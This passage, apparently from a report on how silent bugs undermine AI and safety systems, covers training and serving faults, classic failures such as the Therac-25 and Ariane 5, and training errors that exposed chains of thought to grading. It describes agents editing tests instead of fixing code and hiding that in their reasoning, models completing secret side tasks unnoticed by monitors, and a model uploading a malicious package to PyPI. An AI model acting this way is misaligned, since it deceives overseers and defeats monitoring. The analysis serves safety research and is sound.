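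Large projects have had silent faults too. In 2022, the AI company Hugging Face was training BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights, on 384 chips. The software divided most of the model among the chips but copied some small layers onto several of them, and the copies had to stay identical. Because of a bug, the software limited the size of updates on only one chip, so the copies diverged. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that the fault went undetected for 10 days because neither the loss nor the accuracy looked abnormal. The developers found it while investigating a different error, and needed another nine days to merge the copies and limit the damage.

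Jiang and colleagues reproduced the BLOOM fault in a much smaller model. The fault made the model worse but not useless. With the copies merged, the model's loss on test data was 2.7% higher than it should have been after 2,000 training steps and 4.7% higher after 4,000.

### Cataloguing and detecting silent faults

Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) published an influential early catalogue of deep learning faults, *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*. They found 375 faults of 92 types, such as missing layers, unsuitable loss functions and data in the wrong shape, by examining 1,059 bug reports, code changes and online discussions and interviewing 20 researchers and developers. They then surveyed 21 other developers, at least half of whom had encountered faults in 13 of the catalogue's 15 categories.

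Only 149 of the 375 faults came from written records, and the other 226 came from the interviews. Developers seem to write mostly about problems in code and are less likely to report that a model trained badly, so bug databases probably miss many of the faults this section covers.

Humbatova and colleagues left ordinary programming errors out of their catalogue, although 97 of a random sample of 100 bug reports and fixes from deep learning projects had nothing specifically to do with deep learning. The catalogue does include some poor choices that are not bugs, such as training on unrepresentative data. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* used the same catalogue to classify 25 faults from a public collection. The largest group, with seven faults, was unsuitable values for settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step.

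More recent work has tried to detect silent faults during training. Jiang and colleagues first studied 88 silent errors with known causes. Only about a third came from users' own code. Another third came from the frameworks, and the rest came mostly from mathematical routines, hardware and compilers.

The tool TrainCheck monitors training programs that work correctly and infers rules that should always hold. For example, copies of the same weights on different chips should match, and an update should change the model. It then checks whether another program follows those rules, which doesn't require knowing what the final model should look like.

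TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 real errors that Jiang and colleagues reproduced, all within one training step of the fault taking effect. Methods that checked only for unusual loss or accuracy detected two, and in both cases the model had completely stopped learning. TrainCheck would have found the BLOOM fault almost immediately. It also helped uncover six previously unknown bugs. Its false positive rate was below 2% when it had enough example programs to learn from.

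These results are impressive, but the 20 errors may not be typical. Jiang and colleagues selected well-documented errors with known causes, and the hardest errors to detect are the least likely to be well documented. TrainCheck missed an error that ended training too early and another that corrupted a saved copy of the model. It might also miss a reversed reward, because the copies of the weights would still match and every update would still change the model.

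Plumbline, a system from Wen and colleagues at Amazon, instead checks parts of a training program against trusted references, such as a separate calculation of the loss or the official version of the model. In tests of three frameworks and five models in September and October 2026, it found 61 problems, of which 32 were silent. At least 16 of the silent problems occurred in runs that had passed whole-run checks.

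Checks on individual parts were the first to find 29 of the 32 silent problems, which shows that checking the parts finds faults that checking the whole run does not. The detection rate is unknown, because nobody knows how many other problems the system missed. The method needs a reference that doesn't contain the same mistake. One of the five models had no independent implementation, so Plumbline could not judge its layers. A separate check would easily catch a reversed reward, perhaps by giving the program one good answer and one bad one and seeing which it favoured.

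### Bugs between a trained model and its users

Even if training goes perfectly, a bug in the serving software, which runs a model and sends its answers to users, can change those answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such bugs that made its Claude models' answers worse in August and September 2025.

| Bug | What went wrong | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
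| Routing error | The system sent ordinary requests to servers set up for very long inputs | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour |
| Output corruption | The model sometimes gave a high probability to words that should have been rare | Some requests to Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 |
| Compiler bug | The program sometimes dropped the most probable next word | Haiku 3.5, and possibly some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

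Anthropic introduced the routing error on 5 August. A routine change to how the company spread work among its servers made the error much more common from 29 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one request go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so some people had a much worse experience than others.

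The output corruption put Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers and caused obvious errors in computer code. The compiler bug was harder to diagnose. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a related problem. They removed it in August 2025, believing they had fixed the underlying cause, and this exposed a deeper bug. The bug's effects depended on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. Avižienis and colleagues call this kind of fault elusive.

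Anthropic routinely tested its models' performance and safety and released changes to a small group first, but neither measure exposed these bugs in time. The company gives several reasons. Claude often recovered from an isolated mistake, so it could still complete a test. The evaluations were noisy, the bugs produced different symptoms on different hardware, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

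A simple calculation shows how noise can hide such a bug. Suppose a model answers 80% of test questions correctly on the right server but only 60% on the wrong one. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, its average score falls by

0.008 × 20 = 0.16 percentage points

On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically changes the score by about 1.3 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need about a million questions before the change and another million after it. Even if 16% of requests went to the wrong server, the score would fall by only 3.2 points, which a comparison of two 1,000-question tests could easily miss. Checking directly where the requests went is much more efficient.

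Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the live service. It also switched to an exact method for finding the most probable words, accepting a small loss of speed.

The company reported worse answers but no dangerous ones, so this is not an example of a bug causing a safety failure. It does show that a model can behave differently for users even after the developer has tested it carefully. For instance, the compiler bug could in principle have removed the most probable next word when that word was the start of a refusal.

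### Were OpenAI's goblins a bug?

In November 2025, after releasing GPT-5.1, OpenAI noticed that its models had started mentioning goblins and gremlins unusually often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release. The habit seemed harmless, but it became more noticeable in later models.

The main cause of ChatGPT's goblin mentions was a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. OpenAI had trained its models with a reward for the personality's playful style, and this reward unintentionally favoured creature words too. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, it tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. An average Nerdy response therefore contained about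 78 times as many mentions of goblins as an average response without the personality.

The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. During training, mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy instructions as in answers with them. OpenAI then reused some of the models' answers as examples for further training, which could reinforce the habit. The company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But it had already started training GPT-5.5, which also mentioned goblins often, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to its programming tool, Codex, to discourage this.

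Whether this was a bug depends on what the reward was supposed to do. OpenAI does not describe a mistake in the code, and contrasts the goblins with ordinary "model bugs", which show up clearly in a test or training measurement and can be traced to a specific change. The reward did encourage a playful style, as its makers wanted, but they did not foresee which playful answers would score well. This looks more like a problem of validation than of verification, so "badly chosen reward" describes it better than "bug". Someone could reasonably disagree, because the reward was meant to measure playfulness and partly measured mentions of goblins instead.

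Independently reimplementing the reward formula would reveal a reversed sign, but it would not reveal the Nerdy reward's preference for goblins, because a faithful reimplementation would reproduce it. To detect that preference, developers need to examine which answers the reward favours, as OpenAI eventually did. This would also reveal a reversed sign, so it is the more useful check if developers have time for only one.

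The goblins and the GPT-2 incident had different causes, but in both cases the model remained fluent while learning something its developers didn't want, and correcting the reward didn't undo what the model had already learned. The goblins were easy to notice once people knew what to look for. Other training errors can leave less obvious signs, as when AI laboratories accidentally graded their models' chains of thought.

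### Bugs in safety research

Bugs can also mislead the researchers who study whether AI is dangerous. A 2025 conference paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback made models better at persuading people their answers were right, without making the answers more accurate. The paper presented this as an unintended result of standard practice, which made it more worrying than an experiment designed to produce deception.

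Another group of researchers tried to build on the work and found problems in its code. In one task, a model had to read a story, answer a question with two possible answers and argue for its choice. The training program cut each story to 482 tokens (words or parts of words), although the model could handle about 4,096. This resembles the forgotten `[:1000]` in the invented chat filter. The reward model received the question, the possible answers and the argument, but none of the story.

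The model therefore usually lacked the information it needed to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't distinguish true arguments from false ones. Training could still reward arguments that sounded good. When the critics repeated the original experiment, the trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, with some favoring A and others B. This suggests they had learned to guess and then justify the guess.

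The critics then gave the full story to both models. They also used a newer model that could read longer texts, and asked it to reason before answering. This time accuracy rose along with the reward, the opposite of the original result.

The critics' experiment does not prove that the missing text caused the original finding. When they removed the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower, yet it did not fall during training as it had in the original set-up, so the newer model or the reasoning step must also have mattered. The critics repeated only one part of the study and did not rerun its tests with human judges. They accept that human feedback can reward misleading answers, and dispute only how much this paper shows about ordinary training.

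The researchers replied that popular training tools often cut long texts, and that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because human judges often don't have time to read everything. They stand by their conclusion. If the choice was deliberate, it was not a bug in the code, but the paper had not mentioned it, so readers could not take it into account.

A fault of this kind could just as easily make a dangerous model look safe. For example, a safety test that cut off long answers might miss the harmful part. Researchers may be less likely to look for a bug when they expected the result. The critics at first thought the paper clearly demonstrated something many people in AI safety already suspected, and they noticed the odd pattern of answers only when they ran its code.

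## How a bug can disable a safety mechanism

A bug can disable the filter, alarm or interlock that protects a system's users, and people may not notice until they need the protection. Some of the best-documented cases involve machines without AI, whose failures investigators reconstructed step by step.

### A skipped check in the Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25, a machine that treated cancer patients with electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three of them died from the effects. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed what happened from lawsuits and regulators' files. Their account has gaps because no authority ever officially investigated, as Leveson points out in *Medical Devices*.

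A turntable in the machine moved different equipment into the beam's path. In the "field light" position, operators could check the machine's alignment with the patient's body. The equipment that made the beam safe was then out of the beam's path, so the software was supposed to check the turntable's position before allowing treatment.

A variable called Class3 determined whether this check took place. Zero meant that the software could skip it, and any other value meant that it had to look. The program kept Class3 above zero by adding 1 on each pass through a set-up routine, which ran several hundred times while the machine got ready. But Class3 occupied a single byte, which can hold only the numbers from 0 to 255. In simplified form, the code did this:

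```
class3 = (class3 + 1) % 256     # 255 + 1 gives 0
if class3 != 0:
    check_turntable()
```

The software therefore skipped the check on every 256th pass. On 17 January 1987, at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, an operator gave the "set" command during one of these passes, and the beam came on with the turntable still in the field-light position. The console showed no dose. After five or six seconds the machine paused, and the operator pressed a key to continue, which probably gave the patient a second overdose. He may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of the prescribed 86.

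The machine worked perfectly when AECL's engineers tested it, and they spent a week checking the hardware before they looked for the flaw in the software. They corrected the flaw by setting Class3 to a fixed number instead of adding 1 to it.

AECL's earlier Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. AECL decided not to duplicate all of them in the Therac-25, reasoning that software could do the same job. Another bug shows the effect of this decision. It left the Therac-25 with inconsistent settings when an operator edited prescriptions quickly, and two patients in Tyler, Texas, died. Leveson and Turner report that the Therac-20 had the same bug. At the University of Chicago, where students trained on a Therac-20, the bug blew fuses and tripped breakers as often as three times a week when a new class arrived, but the protective circuits always kept the beam from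 turning on.

This is close to a controlled comparison, since the same bug killed people on one machine and only blew fuses on the other. The circuits also made the bug harder to notice, and nobody traced the blown fuses to the software until a physicist in Chicago heard about the deaths in Texas.

AECL's confidence in its safety mechanisms also delayed the discovery. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. After an overdose in Ontario in 1985, the company blamed a switch, modified the machines and told hospitals that the hazard had fallen by a factor of at least 100,000. That December, more than a year before the fatal overdose in Yakima, a patient there developed a striped burn. The hospital's physicist did not suspect the machine, partly because of AECL's claim.

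After the 1987 accident, AECL added a hardware circuit that detected an unsafe level of radiation and stopped the beam after one pulse. The circuit would work despite any software fault, including those nobody had found. Thirty years later, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use, which gives up much of this advantage.

### Silent alarms in the 2003 blackout

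On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut power to 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It began in Ohio, where operators at the utility FirstEnergy relied on a computer system to sound an alarm when a power line failed. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the last valid alarm arrived at 14:14. The alarm program then stalled, while the rest of the system kept collecting correct data about the grid.

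| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility phones about a line that has briefly failed, and FirstEnergy has no record of it |
| 14:41 | The main alarm server fails, and a backup takes over its programs |
| 14:54 | The backup fails |
| 15:05 to 15:41 | Three major lines touch trees and shut down |
| 15:08 | Technicians restart the main server, but the alarms stay frozen |
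| 15:42 | A control-room operator tells the technicians about the alarms |
| About 16:06 | The cascade of failures begins |

The backup server failed because it had received the alarm program already stalled. The restart did not help. Start-up checks confirmed that every program was running, so the technicians concluded that the alarms worked and did not check with the control room. The operators took the lack of alarms as a sign that the grid was healthy and discounted phone calls that suggested otherwise.

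The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) reports that GE Energy, which made the system, needed about eight weeks to find the cause. The cause was a race condition, a fault whose effect depends on which of two processes acts first. Two processes had written to the same data at the same time and corrupted it, which sent the alarm program into an endless loop. The corruption could occur only during a window of a few milliseconds, and engineers had to slow the software down to reproduce it.

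A GE Energy manager said that the software had run for more than three million hours without triggering the bug, and that more testing might not have revealed it. By the 3/p rule, three million hours without a failure support a failure rate below one in a million hours. More than 100 utilities used the system. If each ran it continuously, they would accumulate about 880,000 hours a year, so this record was compatible with nearly one such failure a year among them.

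NERC, which set reliability standards for the grid, rejected "the alarm processor failed" as a cause in its report *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) and blamed the decisions of people and organisations. FirstEnergy had let trees grow into its lines, and its technicians did not tell the operators that the servers were down. This assignment of responsibility is fair, but the bug still mattered, because working alarms would have alerted the operators to the failing lines while they could still act. The task force also found that the system had no alarm for the failure of its own alarms, a safeguard that could have been added without knowing about the bug.

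### One fault in both of Ariane 5's guidance units

Ariane 5, a European rocket, first flew on 4 June 1996. It had two inertial reference units, which measured its position and motion. They ran in parallel so that the second could take over if the first failed. Both had the same hardware and software, and most of the software came from the older Ariane 4.

The software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal motion from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, which can hold values only up to 32,767. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number became too large to fit. According to the official inquiry report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), engineers had found seven variables that could cause such an error. They protected four and left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the processor's workload and partly because they believed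 those values could never grow too large. Nobody had checked this belief against Ariane 5's planned trajectory.

The specification required a unit to report any such error and then shut down its processor. This is a sensible response to a random hardware failure, because a working backup can take over. Here, both units performed the same calculation on nearly the same measurements, so they stopped almost simultaneously, about 37 seconds into the flight sequence. The rocket's main computer treated diagnostic data from a failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded.

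The calculation that failed had no use after lift-off. It was meant to allow a quick restart if an Ariane 4 countdown stopped in the last seconds, and it would have switched itself off about ten seconds after the failure. The inquiry board also found that a simulated flight with the real units would have exposed the error, but the project had replaced them with software simulators in its full-system tests.

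The safety mechanism therefore turned a small error into a total loss by switching off what the board called "two still healthy critical units of equipment". The board traced this to a habit of planning only for random hardware failures and assuming that software was correct until shown otherwise. It preferred to assume that software was faulty until shown to be correct.

### A trading limit that could not stop a trade

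Knight Capital, the trading firm that lost $460 million after a technician let obsolete code go live, had several safety controls. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explains why those controls failed. The firm neither admitted nor denied most of the SEC's findings.

The obsolete code, called Power Peg, divided a customer's order into smaller ones and counted the shares bought or sold so that it would stop when the order was filled. The firm stopped using it in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 engineers moved the counting function elsewhere and did not retest Power Peg, which now had no way to stop. In July 2012 they installed new code that reused the switch for activating Power Peg, but a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers.

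When the market opened on 1 August, that server began sending orders continuously. The firm's staff tried to fix this by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused those to run Power Peg as well. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to four million trades.

Most of the firm's checks ran before orders reached the faulty program, so they could not detect the extra orders it created. Nothing compared the orders leaving the program with those entering it. The unwanted positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to any control that could stop trading. Staff had to watch a screen that did not display the limits, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The firm's computers had also sent 97 emails mentioning "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened, but they were not designed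 as alarms, and staff did not act on them.

The positions reached about $6.65 billion, growing by an average of nearly $150 million a minute. At that rate, an automatic stop at $2 million would have triggered in about a second. A limit that low might often have interrupted normal business, because the account held several kinds of position, but a $500 million limit would still have triggered in less than four minutes. The firm already had automatic shutdowns for some trading strategies, so it knew how to build one.

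The firm had written down a limit but had not built the part that would enforce it, so no bug disabled a working safety mechanism in this case. People reading a list of the firm's controls could easily have mistaken the written limit for an enforced one.

### The arithmetic of shared causes

Engineers add layers of protection because small probabilities multiply. Suppose a harmful message must pass two filters, and each filter misses one in 1,000 such messages. If the misses are independent, the chance that both filters miss the same message is

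0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Now suppose that 5% of each filter's misses have a cause that defeats both filters at once, such as a shared bug. Writing p for the failure rate of one filter and β for the shared fraction, the joint failure rate is approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.00005 + 0.0000009 ≈ 0.000051

or about one in 20,000. That is 50 times worse than the independent case, and almost all of it comes from the first term. The same formula, with the second term raised to the power of the number of layers, shows which improvements would help.

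| Layers | Failure rate of each | Shared fraction of failures | All layers fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 5% | about 1 in 20,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 5%, common to all three | about 1 in 20,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | about 1 in 200,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | about 1 in 91,000 |

A third filter with the same shared fault adds almost no protection. Reducing the shared fraction from 5% to 1% makes the pair more than four times as reliable without improving either filter.

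The 5% is only an illustration. Measuring the fraction would require observing joint failures, which are rare by design. Even confirming that two filters fail together less than once in 20,000 demands would take 60,000 realistic tests without a joint failure. The calculation also covers accidental failures, not deliberate attacks.

### Why separately written programs fail together

Ariane 5's units failed together because they ran the same program. An obvious remedy, called N-version programming, is to have separate teams write different programs for the same task and use the majority result. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of whether such programs fail independently.

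For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a possible missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already passed several million.

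The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and every one succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. But some inputs made several programs fail at once, up to eight on a single test. If all 27 had failed independently on 1% of tests, a higher rate than any of them had, only about one in 5,000 repetitions of the whole experiment would have included a test with eight or more failures. The researchers rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, according to a passage quoted by Ganssle, a writer on embedded software.

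Separately written programs can fail together without sharing any code because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two filters never miss an ordinary harmful message but each misses 10% of those in a rare dialect, and that 1% of harmful messages are in this dialect. Each filter misses 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000, overall. Both miss the same message with probability

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

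or one in 10,000, even if their misses within the dialect are independent. Multiplying the two overall rates would have given one in a million.

Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately. The experiment was limited to one problem, and most of the programmers had only a few months' work experience. More experienced programmers might share fewer mistakes, but they would face the same difficult inputs. Two programs that sometimes fail together can still be much better than one, but multiplying their individual failure rates does not give their joint failure rate.

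The other objection was that writing N versions costs about N times as much as writing one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with the method again because language models have made programs so much cheaper to produce. But if one model writes all the versions, they may share its habits and misunderstandings, much as students have habits and misunderstandings in common.

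### What the layers around an AI model share

The safety mechanisms around an AI model look different, but they can share dependencies. The faults in this table are invented because outsiders know little about which dependencies the mechanisms in real systems share.

| What the layers share | Possible fault | What it could weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Code | A function cuts every text to 1,000 characters | The filters on users' messages and on the model's answers |
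| Data | Thousands of harmful examples carry the label "harmless" | A filter, and the refusals the model learned from the same examples |
| Infrastructure | A full queue drops records of what users and models did | The monitors for malicious users and for the model's reasoning |
| Underlying model | A monitor misreads a rare dialect in the same way as the model it watches | The model's own refusals and the monitor |

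Several monitors may read the same chain of thought, so a training error that made the model less candid in its chain of thought could weaken all of them. The concern about the grading errors that laboratories disclosed in 2026 is that they may have made models less candid in this way.

The underlying model is probably the hardest of these to separate. A developer's best model may also be its best monitor, because a weaker one might not understand what it reads. A monitor from another company would have less in common with the model it checks, but the developer might have to send confidential data outside, and the two companies may have trained on much of the same text. Shared code is easier to deal with, because an engineer can list the functions that two filters have in common and rewrite the most important ones, or at least test them more heavily.

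### What should happen when a filter stops working

A fail-safe system goes into a safe state when part of it fails. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that ran two separately written programs and switched the signals to red if their results differed. The system did not need to determine which program was right, because stopping the trains is safe and only delays them.

For a chat service, the safe state is usually to send no answer. Suppose the service calls its filter like this:

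```
try:
    blocked = should_block(message)
except Exception:
    blocked = False
```

The last line determines what happens if the filter crashes. As written, the service lets the message through, which engineers call failing open. Changing `False` to `True` makes it fail closed. A programmer might choose `False` just to stop a minor crash from annoying users, without thinking of it as a safety decision.

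A service that fails closed refuses requests when its safety filter is unavailable. If the filter is unavailable for 0.1% of 100 million daily requests, 100,000 requests a day go unanswered. A company may accept this for requests about biology but not for requests about cooking, in which case it could fail closed only where the possible harm is large.

Frequent stops can also lead people to ignore them. The Therac-25 operator in Tyler was used to the machine pausing for no serious reason. When it paused after the first overdose, she pressed the key to proceed, as usual.

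Some systems have no simple safe state. A rocket can't stop in mid-air, so Ariane's inquiry board recommended that sensors never stop sending their best available data (ESA, *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*). An AI agent halfway through moving a company's records may do more damage by stopping immediately than by finishing the current step. Its developer would have to decide in advance where it can safely stop and design the monitor's response around those points.

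A fail-safe design acts only on failures it can detect. The forgotten `[:1000]` never raises an exception, so the code above would let the end of a long message through unchecked, whether it was written to allow or block messages after an error. A monitor that stalls without crashing may also raise no exception. The monitor could send a regular signal, often called a heartbeat, and the system could pause the agent when the signal stops. But FirstEnergy's start-up checks showed the alarm program as running when it was frozen, so a heartbeat should confirm that the monitor is still doing its checks, not just that its program is running.

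### Hardware limits and live tests

A live test sends a known case through the working system. For example, every few minutes a program could submit a message that the filter should block, and alert an engineer if it gets an answer. If someone tests the filter once a month, a silent failure will go unnoticed for half a month on average. With hourly tests, the average falls to half an hour. FirstEnergy could have tested its alarm system the same way, by sending a fake line failure through it.

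Live tests take little effort to run, but they detect only faults that affect the test messages, so those messages need to vary in length, language and format. They also have to take the same route through the system as real messages. If engineers label test messages to keep them out of the statistics, a bug could make the filter fail on real messages but still handle the labelled ones correctly.

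Hardware interlocks protect against a wider range of software faults, including unknown ones, because they do not depend on the software being correct. The Therac-25's new circuit only had to measure radiation, but most harm from a chat service depends on what words mean, which no simple circuit can measure. For AI, hardware therefore suits coarse limits, such as how much data can leave a building that holds a model's weights, or whether a cluster of chips has power. The control Knight Capital lacked was also a coarse limit, which software separate from the order-sending program could have enforced.

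Hardware can also be faulty, and mistakes in describing it can be as simple as mistakes in code. When AECL submitted its plans for the Therac-25's new turntable interlock, American regulators noticed that the description had "high" and "low" signals swapped.

Each added layer also produces false alarms. If two filters each flag 1% of harmless messages and the service blocks any message that either one flags, it can block almost 2% of them. Two separate filters also cost more to run than one, and two teams have to keep them up to date. A second filter would be a waste for a service that gives cooking advice, but the case for one is much stronger where a single missed message could help someone kill thousands of people.

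### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators require one for nuclear power stations and offshore oil platforms. The developer has to make the argument, and reviewers look for gaps in it. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases as a condition for continuing to train the most advanced models.

Requiring a safety argument before training continues could expose some of the faults described in this section while people can still correct them. A reviewer might ask what happens if the monitor stalls, how quickly anyone would notice, and which programs the monitor and the filter share. Engineers could answer the first two questions by deliberately stopping the monitor and timing the response.

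A safety case can also give false reassurance. AECL's safety analysis for the Therac-25 included a probability of four in a billion that the computer would select the wrong mode, but Leveson and Turner found no justification for the number. In 2011, staff at Knight Capital reviewed the firm's risk controls, largely by listing them and confirming that each worked as intended. They did not ask what would happen if the program that sent orders malfunctioned. In March 2012, less than five months before the loss, the chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply with the SEC's rule.

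Reviewers of an AI safety case should be especially suspicious of a very small failure probability calculated by multiplying the failure rates of several safety layers. To justify that number, the developer must show what the layers have in common and why those shared parts are unlikely to fail.

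## Training errors that exposed models' reasoning to grading

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that training errors had exposed their models' chains of thought to the programs that score the models' work. Both companies had meant to keep the chains of thought out of scoring.

### What developers learn from the reasoning

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to make a failing program pass its tests. The agent can repair the program or change the tests. The tests pass either way, and someone who looks only at the result may not notice which it did. If the agent first wrote in its reasoning that the repair was too hard and it would edit the tests instead, a monitor that reads the reasoning can easily catch it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes this kind of monitoring as potentially far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. *Open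 Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy.

In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the dangers of its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic expresses little confidence that any leading model gives a full and accurate account of its reasoning. It claims only that the model probably can't reason at length about something without writing about it. A model does a limited amount of calculation for each word it produces, so to work through many steps it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. When Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, the model did just as well, so the original wording apparently contained no hidden code. But some harmful acts, such as deliberately doing slightly worse at safety research, need little reasoning.

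A model's reasoning can be clear and still hard to interpret. In one incident, a later model, Claude Mythos 5, went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Anthropic reports that the model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. The model may have been candid but mistaken or careless, or it may have known what it was doing. This ambiguity can arise without a training error, but it is harder to resolve if training has rewarded some kinds of reasoning over others.

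### How grading could make the reasoning less useful

In a hypothetical example, a reward model scores attempts at the program-repair task out of ten but doesn't detect when an attempt has changed the tests.

| What the agent does | Mark for the result alone | Mark when the reasoning is included |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs the program | 9 | 9 |
| Changes the tests and says so in its reasoning | 9 | 2 |
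| Changes the tests without mentioning it | 9 | 9 |

A reward model that receives only the result can't directly favour one kind of reasoning over another. If it also receives the reasoning, it penalises an agent that admits to cheating. Training might then teach the agent to repair the program, which would be an improvement, or to cheat without saying so, which may be easier to learn if repairs are difficult. In both cases the developer would see fewer admissions and couldn't tell from the reasoning whether the cheating had stopped.

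Developers can expose a model's reasoning to grading by accident. A developer might reasonably instruct a reward model to penalise dishonesty, expecting it to receive only answers, and a bug could then add the reasoning to its input. The scores would look normal, as they do with many other silent faults in training.

### The errors at Anthropic

In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its report on Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued its practice of not training on the model's chain of thought. Anthropic accidentally departed from this practice when training several later models.

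The largest known error gave reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes (scored attempts at a task). In some cases, the reasoning also reached preference models, which judge how good a response is. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. Anthropic disclosed the error in April 2026 and said that it had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

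*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes two earlier cases of exposed reasoning (CoT is short for chain of thought). Redwood reports that a separate technical error exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. The older Claude Opus 4 also had its reasoning exposed, but apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether it wanted to avoid this, so that case was probably not a bug.

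Training errors also exposed later models' reasoning to grading. A reader commenting on *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* says this happened in 7.8% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.7. For Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) again reports technical errors, in roughly 0.1% of episodes.

Anthropic's stated practice was therefore a little like Knight Capital's $2 million limit, a written rule that nothing enforced. Anthropic reviewed its training tasks in advance for ways to cheat and for rewards that didn't match the instructions. The review found many problems, but it didn't keep the models' reasoning out of the grading.

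### Whether the exposure changed Anthropic's models

Access to the reasoning matters only if it changes the score. Another of Redwood's readers argued that it probably didn't, because the reward in office work or computer use depends on whether the model finished the task, not on its reasoning. This could be right for a program that only checks whether a file is in the correct folder, but it is less convincing for a preference model. Even if the preference model's instructions are only about the task, it might mark down a response whose reasoning mentions a plan to cheat. Since preference models saw the reasoning in some cases, at least part of the 8% could have put pressure on what the models wrote in their reasoning.

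Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets. Its tests of that ability had mixed results. On SHADE-Arena, which gives a model a secret side task and checks whether a monitor notices, Mythos Preview completed the task unnoticed in about 3.8% of the cases where it wrote long chains of thought, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models. On a similar test closer to Anthropic's own work, it did slightly better or slightly worse than its predecessor, depending on the setting. It was worse than Opus 4.6 at protecting a secret password through a long conversation.

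The rise on SHADE-Arena is weak evidence of damage from the grading error. Mythos Preview was generally much more capable than its predecessors, which could by itself explain the rise. Opus 4.6 was also trained with the error but did not show the same ability.

Comparing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 gives a rough test of the exposure's effect, because the exposed share fell from 7.8% to about 0.1% between them. If the exposure had done large and immediate damage, the newer model should have been easier to monitor, but Anthropic found that the two completed secret tasks unnoticed at roughly comparable rates. The reader who supplied the 7.8% figure also noted that Opus 4.8 did not differ significantly on one set of monitorability tests, but had less control over the content of its reasoning than other recent Claude models. Poor control helps monitoring because a model that can't control its reasoning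 will struggle to hide anything in it. However, the two models differed in many other ways, so these results can't isolate the effect of the error.

### How OpenAI tested for damage

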